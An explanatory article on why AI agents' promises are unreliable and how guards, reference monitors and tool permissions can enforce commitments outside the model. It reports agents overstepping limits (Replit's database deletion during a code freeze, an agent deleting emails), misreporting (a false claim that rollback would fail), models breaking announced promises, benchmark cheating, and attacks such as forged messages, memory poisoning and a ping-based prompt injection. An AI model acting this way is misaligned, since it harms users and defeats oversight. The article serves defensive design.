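# Moving an AI model's commitments into fixed state outside the model

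## Why a language model's promise may not hold

A large language model (LLM) is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and so do AI agents, systems in which the model's output can send an email, change a file or place an order. Agents make promises to the people who deploy them and to outsiders. These promises are less dependable than the same words from a person or a company, because the model generates each reply partly at random, the odds depend on the text it has just received, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next by itself. One group of remedies therefore moves the binding part of a promise out of the model and into records and rules that other software enforces.

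### How a model produces a reply

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives a small example. A model receives the words "long explanations of AI are" and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". Some further step has to turn these numbers into one word. Under greedy selection the system always takes the likeliest word, so it always prints "dull". Under sampling it draws at random with the stated odds, and "dull" comes up four times in ten. ChatGPT samples, after discarding the least likely words, and a setting known as the temperature controls how often the draw lands on an unlikely one. The system then adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. (Real systems work with tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word.)

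A model's context is all the text it has before it replies, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of earlier actions. A sampled model is a language model that draws its reply at random, with odds that depend on the context. Two users who send such a model exactly the same text can get different replies, and changing one sentence changes the odds.

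Making a promise does not change the model itself. An instance is one run of the model on one context. A conversation feels continuous only because the software feeds the whole exchange back to the model each time the user writes. A new conversation starts a new instance, which does not have the earlier exchange, including any promise made in it, unless someone copies the relevant part into the new context.

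### Tools and the purchasing agent

A model by itself produces only text. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software offers it, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When the model writes a call in the right format, the software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

A company might use a sampled model as its purchasing agent. The agent reads requests from staff and messages from suppliers, and it has one tool for placing orders and another for sending email. It has promised the company never to place an order above $500. In a chat on Monday, it also promised a supplier that it would send a report by Friday.

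An agent that promises a report by Friday can fail to deliver it without changing its plan. Something has to start an instance of the agent before the deadline, and that instance needs the promise in its context. A promise to keep to a spending limit doesn't require an instance to start by a certain time, but it has to hold in every instance that can place an order, including those whose context never mentions the limit.

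In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make promises that they have no means of keeping. They sent 293 requests, such as a request for a reminder the next morning, to agents with different sets of tools. Four small open models with no tools, and no information about when they would run again, failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% of replies they promised something that no part of the system could carry out, and in 8.7% they reported an action that had never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. It mostly told users that it could not do what they asked.

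Adding a scheduler made it possible for the agent to keep its promises, but the agent still had to call it. The small models left out the call for 7.6% of the commitments that needed one, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 1.2%. Tang and colleagues checked only that a suitable call was present, so a reminder for the wrong day would have passed. When the small models had no tools, telling them plainly what their software could do cut their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. It made no difference when they had a scheduler. Better models evidently make fewer empty promises, but in the purchasing agent's case, the scheduler entry still starts the Friday run, and the sentence in the chat has no effect on it.

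### What a commitment is, and who makes it

A commitment is a promise to do or not do something that has to hold even when breaking it later looks attractive. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes commitment in bargaining as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer hopes to get a house worth $20,000 for $16,000. If the buyer simply says that $16,000 is the limit, the seller may not believe it, knowing that the buyer could pay more. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorized only $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who learns this can only take the offer or leave it. Schelling adds that this tactic wastes flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the constraint.

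Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. He points out that a corporation's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* applies the idea to AI systems, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel has a commitment mechanism. Such mechanisms can stabilize agreements that benefit everyone, but they can also make threats more effective.

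By this standard, the purchasing agent gives up nothing when it writes that it will never order above $500, because the order tool still accepts a $700 order. The sentence stays in the context and changes the probabilities of later replies, perhaps by a lot, but the agent can still place the order.

It is also unclear who made the promise. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which would be a single agent speaking in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which would exist only until another context replaced it. If the supplier's promise came from the agent in Monday's conversation, Friday's instance is a different party that has promised nothing. If it came from the model, every instance inherits the promise, but the model may lack the steady preferences needed to keep it.

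Goldstein argues for that last point by asking the model about each choice in a separate context. Suppose the model gives some probability to two different rankings of A, B and C. Random draws can then lead it to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and anyone who offers the right series of trades can take money from it. The argument assumes that the word probabilities respect the meaning of the sentences and that the model remains uncertain about its preferences. This obstacle disappears in principle within one continuous context, because each answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next. Goldstein compares this with resolute choice, a theory on which a person makes a decision and later sticks to it, even if they now prefer something else.

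Models do not reliably keep their commitments even within one conversation. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Kwan Soo Shin asked six models to follow set procedures and compared what they said with the log of their tool calls. Under the default wording, none of the six ever complied. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten trials and bypassed it each time. The promise was still in the context each time, so memory loss cannot explain the result.

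### Average reliability and worst-case strength

The usual way to rate an agent is by how often it succeeds on average. For a commitment that someone may want to break, a more useful number is its worst-case strength:

worst-case strength = min over x of Pr(kept | x)

Here x can be any context an adversary could construct, and Pr(kept | x) is the probability that the model keeps the commitment when it replies to x. The average instead weights each context by how often it occurs in ordinary use.

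A commitment's average strength can be much higher than its worst-case strength. Suppose the purchasing agent meets 10,000 different contexts equally often. In 9,999 of them, it respects the $500 limit with probability 99.99%. In the other, it receives a forged message from the finance department about an emergency, and the probability falls to 2%. The average strength is then 99.98%, but the worst-case strength is 2%. A supplier who discovers that the forged message works can send it every time.

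Nobody can measure worst-case strength by testing every context, because there are too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 sequences of ten words, and real contexts run to many thousands of words. Testing can show only that worst-case strength is no higher than the lowest rate found so far, and further tests may find a lower one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to averages in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%, so they report safety separately instead of including it in their overall reliability score. One incident behind their concern resembles the purchasing example. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made an unauthorized purchase without the user's confirmation. Their tests cover natural variation and accidental faults but exclude deliberate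 attacks, so even a perfect result would leave worst-case strength unknown.

### Sampling noise and variation between contexts

The purchasing agent can break its limit through sampling noise, even in a context where it nearly always stays within it. It can also break the limit because the context has made a violation the likely reply. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure consistency by repeating identical runs, and robustness by rewording the instructions or disturbing the environment.

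The law of total variance separates sampling noise from differences between contexts. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent breaks its commitment in context x. The total variance of the outcome is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) plus the variance of p(x) across contexts. The first term measures sampling noise, and it is zero if repeated runs in the same context always give the same result. The second is zero if every context carries the same risk. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar split, separating differences across tasks from differences across repeated samples of one task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. They also ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks under identical conditions.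 Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks had results in more than one band (pass, partial or fail).

A result from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows both sources. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of a set of computer tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on only about 36%. So it failed every time on about 22% and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. If every task had the same chance of success, a figure of 78% would imply about 14% per attempt, and ten successes in a row would almost never occur. So the tasks differed a great deal in how likely the agent was to succeed, and there was also plenty of noise. The study measured success at tasks and didn't directly test promises, but keeping a promise to deliver a report also requires completing a task.

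Sampling noise matters more as the draws add up. If the agent breaks a promise with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, then it breaks the promise at least once in n draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model keeps a promise 99.9% of the time, its chance of breaking the promise on any one draw is p = 0.001. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

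| Kept per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

*Probability of at least one violation.*

A busy purchasing agent may reach 1,000 draws in ordinary work. An adversary can reach that many on purpose through context search, which means trying many contexts or sampling repeatedly until the model breaks its commitment.

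The formula assumes the same p on every draw, but p can vary widely between contexts. Suppose the agent always breaks its limit in one context out of 1,000 and never in the rest. Its average violation rate is again 0.1%, but an adversary who tries the bad context will get a violation on the first attempt, and one who keeps repeating a safe context will never get one. Someone relying on the promise therefore needs to know how the violation rate varies across contexts as well as its average.

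### Experiments with announced promises

The most direct evidence on broken promises comes from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on six standard economics games in groups of three to five players. In the public goods game, for example, each player has five tokens and may put any number into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who contributed it, so a player who has announced a contribution of five tokens gains 2.5 tokens by keeping all five instead.

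One model at a time read the rules, the other players' announcements and an announcement it had supposedly made itself, then chose its real action in private. The researchers went through the possible announcements systematically, drew five answers for each situation and took the most common one as the model's decision. On average, the models deviated from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. When deviating could raise a model's own payoff without harming the group, models did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense.

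| Model | Deviation, all scenarios | Lowest and highest game (three players) | Same action in all five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 33–100% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 33–67% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 50–83% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 33–83% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 50–83% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 17–82% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 41–77% | 48.1% |
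| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 0–83% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0–100% | 22.2% |

*Results from Shi and colleagues' one-shot games.*

Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and each possible announcement comes up equally often. A player that ignored its own announcement would deviate from it in half of the scenarios in the two-action games and five sixths of those in the six-action games, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly this rate. For most of the other models, the announcement had some effect on the action, though usually a weak one.

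The table also shows both sources of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all five draws in 92.7% of scenarios, so it had little sampling noise, yet its deviation rate ran from 33% in one three-player game to 100% in another. In the second game, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go, and the model did the opposite of what it had announced in all six scenarios. Qwen3-30B deviated least and was also the least consistent, with five matching draws in only 22.2% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues took the most common of five answers, so their deviation rates hide much of this noise and don't give the probability that a single draw deviates.

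In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it saw everyone's choices and scored the others for trustworthiness. The study covered about 126,000 agent-rounds across GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

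When all the players were the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. It broke 15.3% in the weakest link game, where the lowest effort by any player sets everyone's reward. Across the games, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama-4-Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the model had already written the deviation into its private plan in more than 90% of cases. Rates also changed over repeated rounds. In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that.

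Breaking an announcement did not always do harm. When Llama agents played only with each other, they announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and all of them ended up better off than the GPT-5.2 agents. But an agent that relied on announcements could do badly. A single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents acted as though the others would do as they said, and it earned 0.02 per round while each Claude agent earned 2.62.

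Both studies support only the conclusion that an announcement does not bind a model by itself. The prompts told the models to maximize their own payoff, breaking an announcement carried no penalty beyond the game's own payoffs, and in the one-shot games the models had not chosen the announcement's wording. A company cannot use the rates to predict how often its purchasing agent will exceed $500, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading theirs as estimates for deployed systems. Neither study tested enforcement. *The Compliance Gap* comes closer, because Shin also changed what the models could do. When Shin removed the tools for delegating work, compliance with the set procedure rose from 0% to 75%.

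## What makes a commitment stored outside the model binding

In Shin's experiment, removing a tool changed what the models did, although their agreement to the procedure had not. But moving a commitment out of the model does not always have this effect. A company could store its purchasing agent's $500 limit as a reminder, which the software pastes into every context, or as a record, such as a database entry, which the agent should look up before it orders. It could also build the limit into the order tool as an enforced rule, which blocks any larger order whatever the model writes. A reminder or a record changes only the context, so a $700 order still goes through if the model places one.

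### Reminders and records

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

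Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, blames the deletion on "Pretty Please" policy enforcement, which means asking a model in plain language to follow a rule that it can still break. Replit responded to the deletion by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. If the separation works, an agent in development cannot reach the live data, whether or not it obeys the freeze.

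Fortune's account does not suggest that the agent had lost the instruction. When questioned, the agent said it had violated explicit orders, although a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. In February 2026, a different agent did lose an instruction. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost the instruction when her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software has a model summarize a long context and then continues from the summary. The agent began deleting emails and kept going after several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer. It had worked in a test inbox for weeks, as Goldman (2026) notes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound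 great*, but that inbox was small.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this incident into an experiment. In 100 sessions, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, violations fell from 30 sessions to 13.

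Stronger models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet, and checked which ones survived each summary. Although the summarizing prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' feature requests but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover a feature request from the files it has been working on, but a prohibition may exist only in the context. Lost rules don't fully explain the cheating, though, because the agents that cheated had started before the first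 summary.

Storing constraints separately from the summary makes a model much more likely to follow them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the software then added to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints. When a model had to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint, the list raised compliance from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Compliance was only 94.4% to 98.4% even when the exact constraint appeared right before the question, so storage did not cause most of the remaining failures. At 98.4% compliance, a model making independent purchasing decisions would have an even chance of violating a constraint within about 43 orders.

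A record that the agent has to look up can also fail because the agent never looks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls a check voluntary if the agent can skip it and enforced if no action can go ahead without it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, though they did not report whether it helped the agents keep the rules. A record the agent never reads can still settle a dispute about what the agent promised.

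### How a guard enforces a prohibition

An enforced rule needs a guard, a deterministic program that checks each action the model proposes before the action takes effect. The guard relies on external state, meaning records and rules outside the model that change only through defined operations. Let x be the context, a the proposed action and s the external state, including any facts that the guard takes from trusted sources. Each step then runs as follows:

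1. The model draws an action a, with odds that depend on x.
2. The guard computes G(s, a), and the result is either "execute" or "refuse".
3. The software carries out the action if the result is "execute" and otherwise tells the model that the guard refused it.
4. Authorized updates may change s. For example, the finance department may raise the limit, or the guard may add an executed order to a running total.

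The context x affects which action the model proposes, but it is not an input to the guard G. A forged message about an emergency can make the model much more likely to propose a $700 order, but it doesn't change G's output for that order.

Let V(s) be the set of actions that would break the prohibition in state s. For the spending limit, V(s) contains every order above the limit stored in s. The prohibition then holds in every context, given four premises:

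- Decidable violations: s and a contain enough information for the guard to work out whether a is in V(s).
- Complete mediation: every effect on the outside world passes through the guard.
- Protected state: the model's output cannot write to s, except where the guard records an executed action by a fixed rule.
- Correct guard: the program refuses every action in V(s) that it has the information to identify.

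To see why, suppose that an adversary chooses any context x and the agent breaks the prohibition.

1. Under complete mediation, the guard must have returned "execute" for some action a in V(s).
2. The state is protected, so the guard used the authorized s. The adversary could influence the proposal but not the rule.
3. Violations are decidable, so the guard had enough information to place a in V(s).
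4. The guard is correct, so it returned "refuse", which contradicts step 1.

Therefore Pr(kept | x) = 1 for every x, and the worst-case strength of the commitment is 1. This holds even if the model proposes a $700 order every time. Repeated attempts don't help the adversary either, since 10,000 refused orders do no more harm than one.

The remaining doubt is whether the premises are true. Someone who gives each a 1% chance of being false should put the chance that at least one is false at no more than 4%. Unlike sampling noise, this doubt does not grow with the number of draws. But if a premise is false, an adversary who finds the gap may be able to exploit it every time. The argument also applies only to the rule currently in s. If someone authorized to change the limit raises it to $5,000, the $700 order goes through.

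### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out most of these premises in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to get at data they had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

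Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is the premise of complete mediation. "Tamper-proof" covers both the protected state and the guard's own code. A small guard can still be incorrect, but people have a realistic chance of finding out whether it is. Anderson did not need a separate premise that violations are decidable, because a table of permissions always settles whether a certain user may read a certain file. It may be unclear, however, whether an action breaks a promise written in ordinary language.

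Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

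Anderson wrote that if testers fail to break into a system, the only conclusion is that its security is unknown. Tests of a model's worst-case strength have the same limitation. With a small deterministic guard, people can examine the program itself instead of trying every context the model might receive.

The reference monitor also depends on things it does not provide, including reliable identification of users, physical security and working hardware. Identification is especially important for the purchasing agent. The guard can ignore a forged finance message in the context, but if the same forgery gets the company's software to record an approval in s, the guard will apply that approval as if it were real.

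### Attacks on the premises

A guard on the order tool may not cover every way of placing an order. The purchasing agent can also send email, and if it writes "we accept your offer at $700", the supplier may treat the message as an order. Schneider makes a similar point in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a study of what monitors can enforce. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and some of these may be deep in the system.

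Complete mediation is harder still when agents can run code, because an agent could write its own function for sending email and bypass the tool that the guard checks. Kaptein and colleagues therefore describe complete enforcement as an unproven assumption about the system's design. When the stakes are high, they recommend restricting code execution or confining it to an environment that the guard controls. Their example of a working system is a commercial product whose agents call a policy engine before each step. The policy is enforced only if the agents have no way to act without making that call.

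An attacker can also target the stored state. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and mixes them with harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated the rules in four agents' prompts and three separate checking systems that rely on language models. The list of constraints in Wang and colleagues' experiment has a related weakness, because a model decides what goes on it. The list was a good memory aid, but a guard that relied on it would inherit the model's mistakes.

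Conseca, which Baracaldo also discusses, shows why a deterministic guard isn't enough. A language model writes the policy for each situation, so the guard may correctly enforce a bad policy. Having a model draft the policy in advance is safer, provided that a person reviews the draft and the model can't change it afterwards.

If the guard itself contains a language model, it has a worst-case context of its own. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its agent governance software, rules out language models in the final choice to allow or deny an action, on the grounds that fixed rules give reproducible results and take little enough computation to check before every action. A deterministic guard can still contain bugs. If the limit is $500 a day and two instances each propose a $300 order at the same moment, the guard could check both against a running total of zero and approve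 $600. The guard also needs a safe response to its own failure. Kaptein and colleagues argue that when the guard is unavailable, the system should block all actions wherever the law requires a guarantee, even though this stops legitimate work too.

Whether a violation is decidable depends on how the company words the rule and where the guard gets its facts. A limit of $500 per order allows two orders of $350, so a company that cares about the total needs a limit on the total. The guard must also take the price from the order that the supplier will receive. If it relies on the agent's description, the agent can describe a $700 order as a $480 one.

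A guard can detect some violations only by considering earlier actions. Reading a confidential database and sending an email may each be fine, but sending the email after reading the database may leak data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a deterministic function of the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and a state shared across agents. An ordinary permission is the special case that depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. A prompt does not fit the definition, because it changes the odds of an action without evaluating it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

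### What refusal can enforce

Even a perfect guard can enforce only some kinds of promise. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has no access to the future, or to what the program would have done in another run. From this, Schneider derives three conditions that every enforceable policy must meet:

1. Each run complies or fails on its own, regardless of what happens in other runs.
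2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which roughly means that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. The second condition is needed because the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable run continue even if one more step would make it acceptable.

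The $500 limit passes easily, because an order above it is a violation in any run, is visible in a single step, and is something the guard can refuse. The guard would normally refuse the order and let the agent try something else instead of shutting the agent down. Schneider shows that monitors with this option can enforce the same policies as monitors that can only halt.

A monitor can block actions, but it can't make someone deliver what they promised. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service, and a monitor then blocks the seller from doing anything except providing it. The seller can still break the promise by taking no action.

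If the purchasing agent promised to send its report "eventually", the promise would fail the third condition, because at any point the agent might still send it. A Friday deadline fixes that problem, since anyone can check on Friday night whether the report has arrived. The promise is now a safety property, but a guard still cannot enforce it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Halting would be enough if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the arrival of Friday.

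### Promises that require action

Later researchers modeled more powerful monitors as edit automata, which can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. They proved that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Suppose a rule requires an accounting entry after every order. A run with an order but no entry yet violates the rule, though adding the entry would repair it. The rule therefore fails Schneider's second condition, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it in this form. An edit automaton can hold the order until the agent submits the entry, then release both in the right sequence. If the agent never submits the entry, the automaton never releases the order.

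For the Friday report, the monitor needs a scheduler, because it has to insert an action at a certain time even if no instance of the agent is running. It also needs something useful to insert. A simple program can send a file, but it can't write a good report if the model has failed to produce one.

The company could, for example, schedule software to send the latest figures from the database if no report has gone out by Friday noon. The supplier would get the figures on time, though perhaps without the analysis it wanted.

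Alternatively, the company could leave a deposit with a third party, which pays it to the supplier unless the report arrives by the deadline. If the agent does nothing, the supplier gets some compensation, though no report. The company therefore has a reason to make sure that the agent delivers.

The last option is to alert a member of staff on Thursday, while there is still time to write the report. A person can handle problems that nobody planned for but may be busy or on vacation. Baracaldo notes that older access control systems attach obligations to some decisions, which are actions required before or after access. Research on those systems found that a process may lack the permissions it needs to meet its obligation. The scheduler would have the same problem if it had no access to the sales database.

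In each case, software has to check whether the agent has delivered the report. It can easily check that a file arrived by Friday, but an empty file would pass that test. It could also check for the right headings and a minimum length, but it is much harder to write a rule that tests whether the report is any good.

### Promises that no guard can decide

Suppose the agent also promises to "be fair to the supplier". This promise is harder to enforce than the $500 limit, and Baracaldo's framework helps explain why. It sorts policies by how precisely they are defined and how firmly the chosen mechanism enforces them. In the deterministic region, a mechanism always applies a precise rule, such as a filter that blocks a list of forbidden words. In the stochastic region, a trained model enforces a vague rule, such as "prevent hateful speech", and sometimes makes mistakes.

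Baracaldo accepts both arrangements. It is a mistake to use a prompt for a precise rule that a program could enforce, as happened in the Replit case. By this standard, the $500 limit belongs in a guard, and fairness belongs at least partly in the stochastic region. In a region between the two, software breaks a complex instruction into small parts and checks or repeats the model's work on each.

The company can turn part of the promise into precise rules. For example, it could require the agent to send every bidder the same specification and forbid it to cancel an order after the goods have shipped. A guard can enforce these rules, but the agent could obey both and still treat the supplier badly.

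Other parts of fairness are hard to handle this way even when their meaning is clear. Suppose the agent must not let a rival's confidential price influence its offer. The log of one negotiation cannot show whether it did, because that depends on what the agent would have offered without seeing the price. Schneider uses this kind of information flow as an example of a policy that fails the first condition. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as barring any instance that has seen the rival's price from making an offer. That would prevent the leak, but it would also block offers that the price had not affected.

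A second model could judge fairness directly. If 1% of the contracts the agent proposes are unfair and the judge misses 2% of those, only 0.02% of all proposed contracts are unfair and get through, provided the two models' errors are independent. But an adversary will look for a context that fools both. Baracaldo advises against using the same model to guard itself, since the same attack may work on both copies.

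Scores have difficulties of their own. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, each policy gives the probability that an action violates it, and the system combines the scores as though the risks were independent:

probability of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If ten policies each give a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so the system may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The calculation is deterministic, but the scores may still be inaccurate. In the commercial system that the paper describes, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

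Microsoft's design leaves judgments about open-ended text to earlier stages, such as when people draft the rules. The purchasing company could likewise have an employee review each contract for fairness and let the guard check only that an approval is on file. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces too many requests may approve them without much thought. The guard would still accept those approvals, because it cannot check whether the employee read the contract.

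## Fixed permissions on the model's tools

A company can enforce the $500 limit as a permission on the agent's order tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already offers software for this. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each call from an agent to a tool and checks it against rules about the user's identity and the tool's inputs. The protection depends on which facts the rules can use and how closely the rules match what the company wants.

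### From proposal to execution

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guard whose rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the purchasing agent used it to order eight chairs for $480, the call would go through these steps:

1. The model writes an ordinary tool call with the item, the supplier and the price.
2. The surrounding software intercepts the call before it reaches the order tool.
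3. A separate program looks up the facts that the rules need in the company's own records, such as whether finance has approved the supplier.
4. The guard evaluates the rules. It refuses the call if a fact it needs is missing or garbled.
5. If the guard allows the call, the software records the order as sent and then runs the tool.
6. The software records whether the order succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.

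Because the facts come from company records, the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that finance has approved the supplier. Recording the order before sending it helps when a supplier's website stops responding midway. The order may have gone through, so LeanGuard keeps it on record and doesn't retry it automatically, because a retry could buy the chairs twice. If the guard refuses a call, it can send back the broken rule and a hint, and the model can propose something else.

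Whether a new restriction takes effect also depends on how the rules combine. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, and no rule prohibits it. A new prohibition therefore works even if older rules permit the call. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, instead approves a payment if any active policy allows it. If a company added a policy with a $500 limit but forgot to remove an old one with a $2,000 limit, AESP would still approve a $700 payment.

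### Allowlists and limits on arguments

The simplest permission is an allowlist, a list of the tools the agent may call. The purchasing agent might have tools for reading requests, placing orders and sending email, but none for changing a supplier's bank details. An allowlist doesn't restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool, so it would let through an order for $7,000.

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyzes a gap that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had in its permissions. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it could run "ping", which tests the connection to another computer, without asking. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file (prompt injection) that told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys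 to the attacker's server.

Rules can also limit a call's arguments, the inputs to the tool. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared sets of rules by replaying scripted sequences of tool calls with simulated tools. They turned 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and simulated faults such as timeouts.

| Rules in force | Misuse blocked | Task success |
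|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% |
| Format checks and tool allowlist | 0% | 35.6% |
| Also limits on arguments and budgets | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Also approvals and removal of secrets from output | 68.1% | 6.7% |

*Results from Sigdel and Baral's replays.*

The allowlist blocked nothing because the misuse involved permitted tools. Limits on arguments and budgets blocked most of it, but task success fell by more than half. The guard wrongly refused only 6.7% of harmless calls, but a single refusal can make a task with many steps fail. The replays probably overstate the drop in task success for an AI agent, since a script can't try another way to finish the task after a refusal.

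The company's spending limit is a rule on one argument:

```
refuse order when
    order.price > 500
```

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Suppose an employee asks for ten chairs at $60 each. The agent places two orders of five chairs, each for $300. The guard allows both because each is under the $500 limit, so the company spends $600 on a purchase that the limit was supposed to stop. This can happen without an attack, because a model that is trying to be helpful might split the order after the guard refuses the full one.

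Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call a rule stateless if it depends only on information supplied with the request. Such a rule can't take past spending into account unless other software supplies the figure. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol that lets one AI agent pass limited authority to another, each credential carries a spending ceiling, but here too other software has to add up what the agents spend.

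A stateful rule fixes the chair problem by keeping a running total:

```
refuse order when
    spent_last_24_hours + order.price > 500

when an order is allowed
    add order.price to spent_last_24_hours
    then send the order
```

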